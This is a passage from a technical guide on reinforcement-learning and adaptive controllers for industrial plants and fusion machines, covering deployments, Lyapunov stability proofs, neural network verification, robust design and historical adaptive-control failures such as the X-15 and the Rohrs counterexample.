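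Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several RL controllers run a unit that uses an amine solvent to remove acid gases from natural gas, and steam to regenerate the solvent. Yokogawa trained the controllers on a simulator and introduced them in three phases. It initially reports 10 to 15% less amine and steam use, around 5% less power use and fewer manual interventions, but a detailed evaluation is still under way. The announcement doesn't include the baseline or how long the measurements lasted. Engineer Live's *AI agency* repeats the figures and adds that the plant's safety and interlock functions remained intact. Those functions can prevent an accident, but they don't necessarily keep gas flowing at the specified quality if the learned controllers fail.

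### Coils that no operator could steer

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. Instabilities can grow within milliseconds, too fast for an operator to act on advice. In the conventional design, engineers calculate coil currents in advance and add feedback loops for quantities such as the plasma's position. In 2022, Degrave and colleagues replaced the main functions of that system on the TCV tokamak in Switzerland with a learned policy. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) reports that they trained the policy in a simulator before installing it, and that it turned magnetic measurements directly into commands for all 19 control coils.

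In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues applied the method to a larger machine in San Diego. The standard controller there first reconstructs the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements, then uses PID rules to correct the errors. A small neural network replaced both steps, using the raw measurements to command 18 shaping coils every 250 microseconds. Training took less than a day on 512 processor threads, with random variations in plasma temperature, coil currents and sensor noise.

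The researchers kept the first tests short. The network took over near the end of a discharge so that a failure would not spoil another team's experiment. At first, they left on a conventional loop that corrects vertical position 20,000 times a second. In the next discharge, they extended the network's control from half a second to three seconds and switched that loop off partway through, with no visible loss of quality.

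When heating went beyond the training conditions, the plasma's centre stayed on target, but its outer boundary moved significantly closer to the wall. A second pair of controllers, trained with a different treatment of plasma pressure, held the overall shape to within 1.5 cm and the centre to within 1 cm, even while the heating power changed. Each controller also works for only one arrangement of the patch panel that connects the coils, so rewiring the machine takes the plant outside the environment range.

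The developer, Next Step Fusion, wrote the paper with researchers from the University of California San Diego and General Atomics, which makes it stronger evidence than a press release. After nine successful discharges, the company's chief executive told NS Energy that he would not claim improved performance before peer review.

### What the deployments tested

| Deployment | Did the controller change in service? | What it could fall back on | Variation it met |
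|---|---|---|---|
| Evonik, 1-butene | no updating described; trained on simulations | the operator's own judgement | changing feedstock |
| Google and Trane, two buildings | yes, retrained daily | rule-based controller | weather, cooling demand |
| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi | new versions from engineers | normal DCS operation | weather, maintenance shutdown |
| Aramco, Fadhili | no updating described; trained on a simulator | existing control system and interlocks | ambient conditions |
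| DIII-D | no, trained in a simulator | vertical-position loop, when left on | heating power, fuel pellets, sudden loss of confinement |

Everything in the last column is part of normal operation for the plant or machine, even if some of it is violent. None of the reported results comes from a trial in which someone jammed a valve or made a sensor drift. The deployments are therefore decent evidence that learned controllers can cope with weather and load, but they provide almost no evidence about fault recovery. Yokogawa defines its product as handling unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent", which is too vague to test.

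### When a conventional controller is enough

If a fixed PID or MPC controller already meets the specification across the environment range, a learned one prevents no further violations and must itself be shown to meet the specification. The reactor's rule has one number in it, and a few lines of arithmetic prove how much wear it tolerates. A neural network that saved some coolant would need a new proof, new tests, and someone on site who still understands it ten years later.

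Most of the published savings were measured against manual operation or simple rules, so they don't show whether RL beats good conventional control. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of a District Cooling Energy Plant* (2022) gives a more useful comparison. Its RL controller cut energy costs by 8% against the baseline, about what other researchers had reported for MPC. The advantage over MPC was a much smaller real-time computing load, which matters only where computing time is a problem.

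Conventional control has drawbacks too. Luo and colleagues object that MPC needs a detailed physical model that someone must build, validate and maintain for each building. They add that this effort can be hard to justify for an older building without such a model, unless it is getting a major equipment upgrade. Bloor and colleagues also cite a batch process for which RL outperformed a nonlinear MPC because it handled model errors better. The argument for learning is strongest where the conventional options have failed, as at Yokkaichi, and engineers have already tried cheap remedies such as retuning the loop, adding a measurement or repairing the valve.

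### A procedure for choosing the level

1. Check whether a fixed controller meets the written specification over the whole environment range. If it does, keep it in charge, and consider a learned part only for a saving that would pay for the extra proof.
2. Work out the consequence of the worst output the learned part could send. If it could injure someone or wreck equipment, limit its authority to what the conventional loop can absorb, or have a safety filter check each action before it reaches the plant. The safety instrumented system stays out of its reach at every level.
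3. Compare speeds. Measure the time from the first wrong output to the crossing of a limit, and subtract the time needed to notice the error and take over. An operator may need minutes. If nothing is left, neither an operator nor a switch to another controller will save the specification.
4. Try out the fallback from the states in which the learned part might leave the plant, including with a worn valve. If the fallback is a person, that person needs regular practice.
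5. Choose the lowest level that delivers the benefit, and start below it, as the operators at Yokkaichi did when they typed in the outputs by hand. Decide separately whether the learned part may keep changing in service, since that adds to the burden of proof at any level.

The reactor tank can pass the point of recovery within four steps. If a step lasts one second, no operator can react in time. Switching to the conventional rule after an error is also too late to keep the tank within the 3-degree limit, because a single wrong command takes a tank that is already 2 degrees too hot to 5.2 degrees too hot. Direct control would therefore need a check on every action before it reaches the valve. If the aim is to save coolant, letting the learned part move the setpoint by up to 0.4 degrees is a better choice, and the loop would still tolerate losing about 16% of the valve's strength.

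## Prove that a trained, fixed controller is stable

Passing every test doesn't prove that a learned controller is stable, because each test covers one starting temperature and a limited time, while the tank can start from any temperature and has to run for years. If the controller no longer changes, an engineer can sometimes prove stability instead. The usual method goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who showed in 1892 how to do this without calculating any trajectories.

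### Lyapunov's direct method

The method needs a function V of the plant's state that is zero at the operating point and positive everywhere else, much like the energy of the ball in the bowl. V must also grow with distance, so that a small V means a small deviation. The plant is asymptotically stable if, at every state x in a region around the operating point,

V(next state) − V(x) ≤ −α(|x|)

where α is zero at zero and grows with the deviation. If V merely never rises, the plant stays near the operating point but may not return to it.

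The inequality covers only one step. But if it holds throughout a region that the plant cannot leave, every step ends at another state where it holds, so V keeps falling for as long as the plant runs. The engineer therefore only has to check that V falls from every state in the region.

A step that lowers V can still take the plant out of the region, for example from the corner of a box of temperatures and pressures. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) rules this out by accepting only starting states where V is below a threshold. The method enlarges the box until it contains every state the plant can reach from the original box in one step, and sets the threshold to the smallest value of V in the added rim. A plant that starts in the original box with V below the threshold can't land in the rim,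 because the step lowers V. These starting states therefore form an invariant set, and the plant returns to its operating point from all of them. They are a certified part of the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the plant returns.

For a plant with disturbances, Schoellig and colleagues give a version with one more term:

V(next state) − V(x) ≤ −α(|x|) + σ(|w|)

A disturbance may now raise V near the operating point, but farther out the α term wins. This proves input-to-state stability. In the healthy reactor near its setpoint, the next deviation is 0.5x + w. With V = x², squaring gives 0.25x² + xw + w², and since xw is never more than 0.25x² + w²,

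V(next state) ≤ 0.5·V(x) + 2w²

With disturbances of at most 1 degree, each step halves V and adds at most 2. V therefore settles at 4 or less, and the deviation settles at 2 degrees or less, which agrees with the earlier calculation.

### The reactor's controller as a neural network

The reactor's rule u = −1.2x, with the valve limits at −4 and 4, is already a small neural network. A ReLU unit, the commonest building block of such networks, passes on a positive input and outputs zero otherwise. Two of them reproduce the limited controller exactly:

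u = 4 − ReLU(1.2x + 4) + ReLU(1.2x − 4)

The network has three linear pieces:

| Deviation x | Action u | Next deviation without disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| below −3.33 | 4 | 1.1x + 2 |
| −3.33 to 3.33 | −1.2x | 0.5x |
| above 3.33 | −4 | 1.1x − 2 |

V = x² falls whenever the next deviation is closer to zero than the present one. This always holds in the middle piece. In the upper piece, 1.1x − 2 is less than x as long as x is below 20, and the lower piece is symmetric. Without disturbance, V therefore falls for every non-zero deviation smaller than 20 degrees in either direction. At 20 degrees the deviation stays constant, and beyond that it grows at every step.

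A tank that starts 19 degrees too hot does return, but it cools by only 0.1 degrees in the first step and needs 30 steps to reach the middle piece. It violates the 3-degree specification throughout those steps.

With disturbances of up to 1 degree, the worst next deviation is 1.1x − 1 in the upper piece, which is less than x only below 10 degrees. In the middle piece it is 0.5x + 1, which is less than x only above 2 degrees. From any deviation below 10 degrees, the tank therefore returns to the band |x| ≤ 2 and stays there. (If the disturbance never lets up from its maximum, the tank gets as close to the band as anyone could measure.)

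Checking three pieces took a few lines, but a network with n ReLU units can have up to 2ⁿ pieces, one for each combination of active and inactive units, although many combinations can't occur. For fifty units, that limit is about 10¹⁵. V is often a network too, and the check has to evaluate it before and after the step. Predictive control has a similar problem. Wu and Drgoňa (2026), in *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*, note that engineers can calculate an MPC's control law in advance, but the number of regions in it grows exponentially with the number of constraints, the number of parameters and the length of the plan.

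### Training a controller together with its proof

V = x² worked because the reactor has one state variable and simple equations. For a harder plant nobody may know a suitable V, so researchers train a network to represent it, alongside the controller. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's procedure is typical:

1. Train the controller to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, the standard optimal rule for a linear approximation of the plant. Training both networks together from random starting values often fails.
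2. Train V for this controller. At sampled states, the training loss penalises any failure of V to fall by a chosen margin.
3. Train both together. Every ten rounds, search for counterexamples by starting from random states and moving in the direction that makes V rise most. Add the states found to the training data.
4. Give the two networks to a verifier, a program that tries to prove the inequality for all states. If it fails, add the states it returns to the data and go back to step 3.

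The search in step 3 is fast but can't prove anything. Only the verifier covers the states between the samples.

The choice of network for V can reduce the verification work. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use designs that are zero at the operating point and positive elsewhere whatever their weights, so the verifier only has to check that V decreases. One of these, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network, also keeps V between two quadratic functions. But this adds a quadratic term to the verification problem, which generally makes it slower to solve.

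In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out that counterexample training typically needs a specially designed starting point and may produce networks that are hard to verify. Their alternative, certified training, puts the verifier's worst-case bound into the loss. For a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane, the resulting networks were five times faster to verify than those from counterexample training.

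### How verifiers work, and how far they reach

Satisfiability solvers such as dReal search the region for a state from which V doesn't fall. If none exists, the inequality holds. These solvers accept many kinds of equation but become very slow as the problem grows. Mixed-integer solvers, which Ledesma Martin and Pauli use, first calculate the range of each ReLU unit's input over a small cell of states. A unit needs a yes-or-no variable only if that range allows it to be either on or off. The solver rules out most combinations of values without checking them individually, but its worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of these variables.

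The third approach calculates bounds and splits the region wherever they are too loose. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, passes ranges through the formulas. For reactor deviations between 1 and 2 degrees, the action lies between −2.4 and −1.2, so the next deviation lies between −0.1 and 1.6. These bounds allow V to rise from 1 to 2.56, so they don't prove that it decreases. The true next deviation is half the present one. The bounds are looser because interval arithmetic treats the deviation and the action as independent, although a hotter tank gets more cooling. Splitting the range at 1.5 is enough to prove that V decreases in the upper half, and splitting the lower half at 1.25 proves it for the rest.

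Li and colleagues describe alpha-beta-CROWN, a verifier that uses linear bounds in x, which preserve the link between temperature and cooling. These bounds settle the whole range from 1 to 2 without splitting it. Where the bounds are inconclusive, the program splits the region and handles tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. The program returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown", which an assessor should not treat as proof.

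*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that interval methods often give useless bounds over large regions. It uses limits on the network's curvature to get tighter bounds.

All these methods have trouble at the operating point itself, where V is already zero and can't fall further. Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave a small neighbourhood of that point out of the check. They say the check can still show that the plant gets close to its operating point and stays there, but it doesn't establish asymptotic stability. The difference hardly matters for a tank whose thermometer is accurate to a tenth of a degree. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) combines two checks for a controller that keeps an iron ball at a chosen height. dReal verified the Lyapunov conditions over the wider region, and a classical test using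 a linear approximation showed that the loop is stable close to the operating point.

The verified systems are small. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use an inverted pendulum and a path-tracking problem, and the iron ball has three state variables. The drone in Li and colleagues' comparison usually has six. Li and colleagues report the fivefold gain in speed but not the running time in hours or the size of the certified region, so it is hard to judge from their result how much computation the method needs.

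Verification of this kind suits a single loop or a small unit much better than a whole plant, which can easily have dozens of state variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten slices produces a thousand boxes for three variables, a million for six and 10²⁰ for twenty. A verifier that splits boxes only where necessary needs far fewer, but the number of variables is still the main obstacle.

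### Predictive control with a terminal set

Constraining where an MPC's plans end can make it stable. The engineer chooses a terminal set, a small invariant set around the operating point in which a simple controller is known to work, and requires every plan to finish inside it. If the MPC has a valid plan now, it can form another at the next step by keeping the remaining actions and adding one move by the simple controller, provided the model is right. With a suitable cost on the final state, the cost of the best plan falls at every step and serves as the Lyapunov function.

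For the undisturbed reactor, the band |x| ≤ 2 can be the terminal set, with u = −1.2x as the control rule inside it. Under full cooling, a three-step plan reaches this band from up to about 6.5 degrees, and a seven-step plan reaches it from 10 degrees. Longer plans extend the guarantee to more starting states but take more computing.

If the model is learned, the terminal set must stay invariant despite the model's errors. Schoellig and colleagues say such sets are often hard to construct, and that in practice engineers use sampling, a backup controller or soft constraints instead. An assessor who reads that an MPC is "stable by design" should ask which of these the engineers used.

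Replacing the MPC with a fast network that imitates it also weakens the proof. Wu and Drgoňa report that guarantees for such networks are usually only probabilistic. A hard bound on the difference between the network's output and the MPC's can restore a definite guarantee, because the difference then acts like a bounded disturbance. In the reactor, the difference must not exceed 1 unit, the same limit as for a clamped correction. Kernel methods, another kind of function fitting, can supply such bounds but scale poorly to plants with many variables. Wu and Drgoňa's method trains the network by simulating the closed loop and derives a definite guarantee from a finite number of samples. This guarantee covers constraints such as temperature limits, not stability, and it assumes that a suitable sequence of actions exists from every safe start.

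### Limits on a network's gain

Some proofs need only a limit on how strongly the network can react. Suppose a learned correction v joins the reactor's rule, which gives

x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) + 0.5·v(k) + w(k)

If the network's correction is never larger than L times the deviation, the loop is stable for any L below 1. The small-gain theorem gives the same bound, because a loop of stable parts is stable if the product of their gains is below 1. A steady correction of 1 unit moves the tank by 1 degree, and the network responds to a 1-degree deviation with at most L units, so the product is at most L. Meeting the 3-degree limit as well requires L to be at most 1/3.

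Engineers can enforce such a limit during training. Schoellig and colleagues describe spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer's weights so that the product of the layers' gains stays below a chosen value. This product can be much larger than the network's real gain. For the two-unit network above, it is 2.4, although the action never changes by more than 1.2 units per degree.

A gain limit can't stabilise the reactor by itself, since a network that always outputs zero has zero gain and the reactor still runs away under it. The small-gain argument works here because the conventional rule has already stabilised the loop. This is a good reason to keep a proved controller in the design and let the learned part only correct it. Lin, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) also build on an established method in *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*.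 They guide RL training towards stable policies using iterative learning control, which corrects a batch recipe from one run to the next. Guiding training gives a weaker guarantee than keeping the proved controller in the loop, unless a separate argument shows that the finished network is stable.

For a network that controls the plant on its own, a sector bound is more useful. It requires the action to lie between two straight lines through the operating point. In the reactor, V = x² falls as long as the action opposes the deviation x by between 0.2 and 4.2 units per degree. The limited controller applies 1.2 units per degree near the setpoint, but only 4/|x| beyond 3.33 degrees. This falls to 0.2 at 20 degrees, so the region of attraction ends there.

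### Why reinforcement learning brings no guarantee of its own

Standard model-free RL maximises an expected sum of rewards, and the controller with the highest sum can make the loop unstable. Many algorithms multiply rewards by a discount factor for each step into the future. Suppose the factor is 0.8 and the reward at each step is −(x² + 50u²), which penalises valve movement heavily. Ignoring the valve's limits, the best rule is about u = −0.106x, under which the deviation grows by 4.7% per step. Perfect training would still produce this unstable rule, because discounting gives penalties ten steps ahead only about a tenth of their full weight. With a factor of 0.99, the best rule for the same reward is stable.

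Quan notes that with a properly constructed cost, a stable policy can also be optimal. But even with a good reward, training only approximates the best policy, using the states visited during training. According to Schoellig and colleagues, model-free RL does not explicitly model its estimation errors, and the algorithm does not bound the policy's error in states that training did not visit.

Lin and colleagues say that process engineers hesitate to adopt deep RL partly because it lacks formal stability guarantees. The proof has to come from an extra step, in which an engineer with a model of the plant gives the frozen policy to a verifier.

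### Random environments and robust design

Domain randomisation means training one controller on many simulated plants with different parameters, in the hope that the real plant resembles some of them. The fusion controllers at DIII-D were trained in roughly this way. It usually makes a controller less sensitive to errors in the simulator, but good average performance over the simulated plants doesn't guarantee good performance on a particular real plant.

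Suppose 95% of the simulated reactors have a recently cleaned cooler, with b at 1, and 5% have a badly worn valve, with b at 0.35. Among rules of the form u = −Kx, a gain K of about 1.15 gives the smallest average squared deviation under random disturbances. With the worn valve and a constant disturbance of 1, that gain lets the tank drift to 3.3 degrees, which breaks the specification. Random simulations would seldom show this, because their disturbances rarely push in the same direction for long.

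Robust design starts from the range of b and the worst disturbance. To stay within the 3-degree limit for every b from 0.35 to 1 without reaching the valve's limits, K must lie between about 1.24 and 1.33. Choosing 1.25 raises the average squared deviation by only about 1%. The proof uses the same V for the whole range, so it also covers a b that changes from step to step.

The calculation can also show that a requirement can't be met. At 3 degrees too hot, the reaction and the worst disturbance add 1.3 degrees per step, and the valve removes at most 4b degrees. If b is below 0.325, no controller can keep that tank within its limit. Domain randomisation would still return a controller for a range that includes such values, without indicating that the task is impossible.

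Random testing gives useful statistical evidence about the simulator. If 1,000 randomly drawn simulated plants all pass a test, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of plants drawn the same way would fail it. This is evidence about the factory only if someone can justify the random distribution, just as robust design depends on justifying the range. Where a worst-case proof is feasible, it is the better basis for a hard temperature limit. Randomised training is still a reasonable way to find a candidate controller for the proof.

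### The proof is about the model

The main objection to all these proofs is that the plant may not behave as their equations describe. For example, the proof of the reactor's 20-degree region of attraction relies on the factor 1.1 still holding at 200 °C, although the reaction already runs at a different speed at 190 °C.

Omitting a variable from the model can do more damage than getting a number wrong. With u = −2x, the model of the healthy reactor gives a next deviation of only 0.1x. If the valve responds one step late, the equation becomes x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) − x(k−1), and the temperature swings around the setpoint indefinitely, even without any disturbance. Collecting more data about b wouldn't reveal the mistake. The proof needs a second state variable for the delayed action.

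The usual way to handle model error is to bound it and include it in the disturbance w. If the true b differs from 0.5 by Δ, the error in the next temperature is Δ·u. Within the 3-degree band u is at most 3.6, and the healthy loop can tolerate another 0.5 degrees of disturbance. It can therefore absorb any Δ up to about 0.139, which means a b from 0.361 to 0.639. The exact calculation allowed b up to 1.472. Treating the error as an arbitrary disturbance ignores that a stronger valve mostly helps, so the method is safe but can reject values of b that are also safe.

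The bound on Δ has to come from data, and data from normal operation may not be enough. While the controller applies exactly u = −1.2x, the engineer can learn only the combined factor 1.1 − 1.2b from the records. To separate the valve's strength from the reaction's speed, the engineer has to add small random test moves to the action. With moves of half a unit and disturbances spread evenly between −1 and 1, 100 steps determine b to within about 0.23 at 95% confidence, which is too coarse, but 400 steps determine it to within about 0.12, which is enough. During the test, the moves also disturb the tank by up to 0.25 degrees.

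Bounds are harder to get for more complicated plants. Schoellig and colleagues cite a result showing that, even for some linear systems, the data required can grow exponentially in the worst case. They also describe getting reliable error estimates for neural networks as an unsolved problem. Gaussian processes, which predict a curve together with a margin of uncertainty, provide such estimates directly, but the estimates depend on assumptions about the curve's shape.

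In one example, a program learned the height of bumpy ground from measurements with a gap in the middle. With suitable assumptions, either the uncertainty margin widened in the gap or the prediction there was correct. With wrong assumptions, the predictions were biased and overconfident. An MPC then used the learned ground to drive a car with a speed limit. Without a margin for uncertainty, the car exceeded the limit. A margin of two standard deviations reduced the violations but raised the cost, and new measurements in the gap then lowered it.

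Another approach avoids fitting a model. Schoellig and colleagues show how to calculate a stabilising controller directly from recorded data if the plant is linear and the data are noise-free and varied enough. The method relies on the assumption that the plant is linear instead of on a model. Given enough data, a predictive controller of this type matched one with the exact model on flat ground. On bumpy ground with noisy measurements, it needed more data and an error remained.

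Error bounds answer the objection well if the model contains the right variables and the data cover the states in the proof. If a bound holds with 95% confidence, the stability conclusion does too, even when the Lyapunov calculation is exact. After fouling or a valve replacement, the engineer needs new data, or at least a check that recent measurements still fit the old bound.

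## Check how adaptation can make a stable loop unstable

Adaptation can make a plant unstable even when each version of the controller is proved stable on its own, because the changes between versions can add energy to the loop. Repeating the stability proof after every change is therefore not enough.

### Two stable loops that are unstable together

Suppose a plant has two state variables, p and q, and a controller with two settings. Without disturbance, the loop changes the state in one step as follows:

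Setting A: p becomes 0.5p + 2q, and q becomes 0.5q

Setting B: p becomes 0.5p, and q becomes 2p + 0.5q

In matrix form these are [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]]. Both have eigenvalues of 0.5, so either setting is asymptotically stable if the controller keeps to it, and the state eventually shrinks by roughly half at every step. The state can grow first, though. From p = 0 and q = 1, setting A raises p to 2, where it stays for another step before falling to 1.5 and then 1.

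If the controller alternates between the settings, starting with A, the state (p, q) goes from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), (1, 4.25), (9, 2.13) and (4.5, 19.1). Each pair of steps multiplies the state by about 4.5. It grows because each setting adds twice one variable to the other, and the controller switches before the decay sets in.

Holding each setting for long enough makes the loop stable. If each hold lasts four steps, the state still grows by just under 1% per cycle, but with five steps it shrinks to about 39% of its size each cycle. The holds needn't be equal, because any hold of at least five steps reduces the distance from the operating point, √(p² + q²), to at most 63% of its starting value. Engineers call such a minimum holding period a dwell time.

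In Lyapunov's terms, each setting has its own energy-like function, but no single function falls under both. The reactor did not have this problem because it has only one state variable, and V = x² falls under every acceptable gain. For a larger plant whose controller keeps changing, the engineer needs either one Lyapunov function that covers all the parameter values the controller may take, or a limit on how fast it may move between them. Google and Trane's chiller program retrained daily and acted every five minutes, so it kept each version for about 288 steps. That is probably long enough for this kind of growth to die out, but a controller that updates after every measurement keeps each version for only one step.

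### The MIT rule and the X-15

Adaptive control was the first field to face this problem. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the field to the 1950s, when Drenick and Shahbender defined an adaptive system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. Aircraft motivated the work because the same movement of a control surface has a very different effect at different speeds and altitudes, so a fixed gain suits only part of a flight.

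In 1958, Whitaker and others proposed what became known as the MIT rule. A reference signal describes how the plant should respond, and e is the difference between the plant's output and that reference. The rule changes a controller parameter θ at the rate

dθ/dt = −γ · e · (∂e/∂θ)

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. The last factor tells the controller which way a change in θ would move the error. This is gradient descent, the method behind most neural network training, applied while the plant is running. The error the rule reacts to came from earlier values of θ, however. If the lag is long enough, the correction arrives after the error has changed sign and makes it worse. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that the rule can cause instability, especially when there is enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter.

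X-15-3, one of NASA's rocket-powered X-15 research aircraft, carried an early adaptive controller, the MH-96. It was the only aircraft in the programme with an adaptive flight control system, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a later NASA analysis. On 15 November 1967 it went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5, and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. At that height the air is less than a thousandth as dense as at sea level, so the effect of a control surface, the aircraft's equivalent of b, changes greatly as the aircraft descends.

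In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the anomalous behaviour of that flight by simulating the aircraft's full motion with a detailed model of the MH-96. They then used later theory to design a controller with a stability proof. The reproduction is good evidence that the adaptive controller played a part, but weaker evidence that a better controller would have saved the aircraft, since nobody knows how the pilot would have flown with it.

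### A stability proof for an adaptive controller

From the 1960s, researchers replaced the MIT rule with update rules derived from a Lyapunov function. The best known family is model reference adaptive control. Its simplest case needs one state variable and one adjustable gain. It works in continuous time, where dx/dt is the rate of change of x:

- Plant: dx/dt = a·x + b·u, with a unknown and b known to be positive.
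- Reference model, which describes the wanted response m to a command r: dm/dt = −c·m + b·r, with c positive.
- Controller: u = −K·x + r, with K adjustable.

Some ideal gain K* would make the plant behave exactly like the reference model. It satisfies a − b·K* = −c, an equation called the matching condition. The designer can't calculate K* because a is unknown, but can use its existence. Subtracting the reference model from the plant gives the rate of change of the error e = x − m:

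de/dt = −c·e − b·(K − K*)·x

Take as Lyapunov function

V = e² + (b/γ)·(K − K*)²

which counts both the error and the distance of the gain from its ideal value. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = −2c·e² − 2b·(K − K*)·e·x + (2b/γ)·(K − K*)·dK/dt

The middle term could have either sign. The designer removes it by choosing the update law

dK/dt = γ·e·x

The last two terms then cancel, even though K* is unknown, and dV/dt = −2c·e². V can't rise, so the error and the gain stay bounded, and a further argument shows that the error goes to zero. V stops falling once the error is zero, whatever the gain, so the proof doesn't establish that K reaches K*.

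The proof's matching condition assumes that the plant's structure is known exactly. A gain K* exists only if the real plant has one state variable, no delay and no other dynamics. If the valve takes a moment to respond, no value of K makes the plant match the reference model, and the error equation gains terms that the update law does not cancel. The derivation also leaves out disturbances, which add a term 2e·d to dV/dt. When the error is small, this term can outweigh −2c·e², and V can rise.

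In the reactor the reference is simply to stay at the setpoint, so e equals x, and a step-by-step version of the update law is

K(k+1) = K(k) + 0.001·x(k)²

With no disturbance, x shrinks and K settles. With a constant disturbance of 1, x never reaches zero, so K climbs at every step. K rises from 1.2 to 2 in about 400 steps, while the deviation falls from 2 degrees to 1.1, so the temperature record keeps improving. But if the valve responds one step late, the loop is stable only for K below 2. Above that, the temperature starts to swing, which makes x² larger and K climb faster. K can't fall, because x² is never negative. Even if the valve responds without delay, this sampled loop becomes unstable at a gain of 4.2, which K would reach after about 5,000 steps. The proof doesn't account for this danger because the continuous model has no upper limit on the gain.

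Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such drift to windup, the familiar fault of an integral term that keeps accumulating an error it can't remove.

### The counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues

By about 1980 several groups had proved global stability for adaptive controllers much more general than this one. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, pointed out that all these proofs assumed a known relative degree, which is roughly the number of lags between the action and the measurement. Nobody really knows this number, because every physical plant has fast dynamics that the designer leaves out. They also stressed that an adaptive loop is nonlinear, so unlike a fixed linear loop, it can be stable under one disturbance and unstable under another.

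Their simulated plant, with s standing for differentiation, was

2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The design included only the first factor, a simple one-second lag. The second factor is well damped and dies out about fifteen times as fast, so most engineers would probably leave it out. The reference model was 3/(s + 3). The controller calculated its action as k_y times the output plus k_r times the setpoint, and adapted both gains from starting values of k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14. With fixed gains, the loop would pass a standard stability test for k_y down to about −17, far below its starting value.

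| Setpoint | Disturbance at the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, then unstable |
| 0 | constant 3 | output seems to settle, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the plant's response lags by half a cycle, so each correction reinforces the error it should cancel. In the first run, the oscillation and the gains grew together until the loop went unstable. At that moment, the gains were still well inside the range in which the linearised loop is stable. As with the two settings, an engineer who froze the controller and tested it would have passed it.

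The fourth run is more worrying for a plant, because the disturbance was at a harmless frequency. The update law multiplies the error by the measured output. Both contained the same oscillation, so their product generally had a nonzero average, which the controller kept adding up. The output settled into a small, steady swing while k_y drifted until the loop became unstable. A constant disturbance had the same effect. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance left in the output, so halving that disturbance only makes the plant take four times as long to fail. When the fast dynamics were less well damped, a disturbance of 0.1 destabilised the loop in about the same time as 0.5 had before. Filtering the measurements didn't help.

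In an earlier report under the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that the existing algorithms could not be considered serious practical alternatives to other control methods. The 1985 paper is milder and accepts the algorithms where something else guarantees stable control, such as a switch to a backup controller known to be stable.

### Why good regulation hides the plant

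In a commentary printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Karl Johan Åström offered another explanation, which was that a constant setpoint carries enough information to determine only one parameter, while the controller was adjusting two. The gains support his explanation, because at a constant setpoint every pair on the line k_y + k_r = 0.5 gives the right output. These pairs include −1 and 1.5, and also −18 and 18.5, which is unstable. Steady data can't distinguish between them, so even a small disturbance can push the gains along the line.

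What is missing is persistent excitation. Let φ(k) be the list of signals that multiply the unknown parameters, here the output and the setpoint. These signals are persistently exciting if there is a window length T and a number α above zero such that, in every window of T steps and for every direction v of length 1,

sum of (v·φ(k))² ≥ α

Annaswamy and Fradkov report that the parameters converge to their true values if and only if the signals keep varying in every direction, by at least a fixed amount, for as long as the plant runs. If the output and the setpoint both stay at 2, the signals have no component in the direction (1, −1), which is the direction in which the gains drifted.

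Good control tends to remove this variety. For example, the reactor's records under u = −1.2x are not enough to separate the valve's strength from the reaction's speed. As a controller improves, x also shrinks, so disturbance and sensor noise make up more of what remains. A controller that learns from its own successful operation therefore gets steadily poorer data. In 1960 the Soviet researcher Feldbaum described this conflict as dual control, in which the controller must probe the plant to learn about it but also act cautiously to keep it stable.

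As the derivation showed, a controller can hold its setpoint without knowing the true parameters, but this becomes dangerous when disturbances are also present. Annaswamy and Fradkov recount a 1985 example by Anderson, in which the controller estimates two parameters of a simple plant at a constant setpoint. The estimates drift until the factor that multiplies the deviation at each step reaches −1, and the output then breaks into large oscillations. These oscillations supply the missing excitation, so the estimates correct themselves and the plant becomes quiet until the next drift. Engineers call this bursting. The output gives little warning because the plant runs well right up to the burst, so the drifting estimates are a better warning sign.

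One remedy is to add test signals. For one class of adaptive controllers, Annaswamy and Fradkov give a condition under which everything stays bounded: the level of excitation must exceed the largest disturbance multiplied by a constant that depends on the reference model. The test signals must therefore be large enough to outweigh the disturbances, and they move the product off its target while they last. They must also be slow enough not to excite the neglected dynamics. In the first run by Rohrs and colleagues, a large, varied setpoint signal excited those dynamics and destabilised the loop. Åström's other suggestion is less disruptive. The controller can monitor the excitation and stop adapting when there is too little, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data."

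### Repairs and what they cost

Most other repairs change the update law. The drifting reactor, with a valve that responds late and a gain limit of 2, is a convenient test for them.

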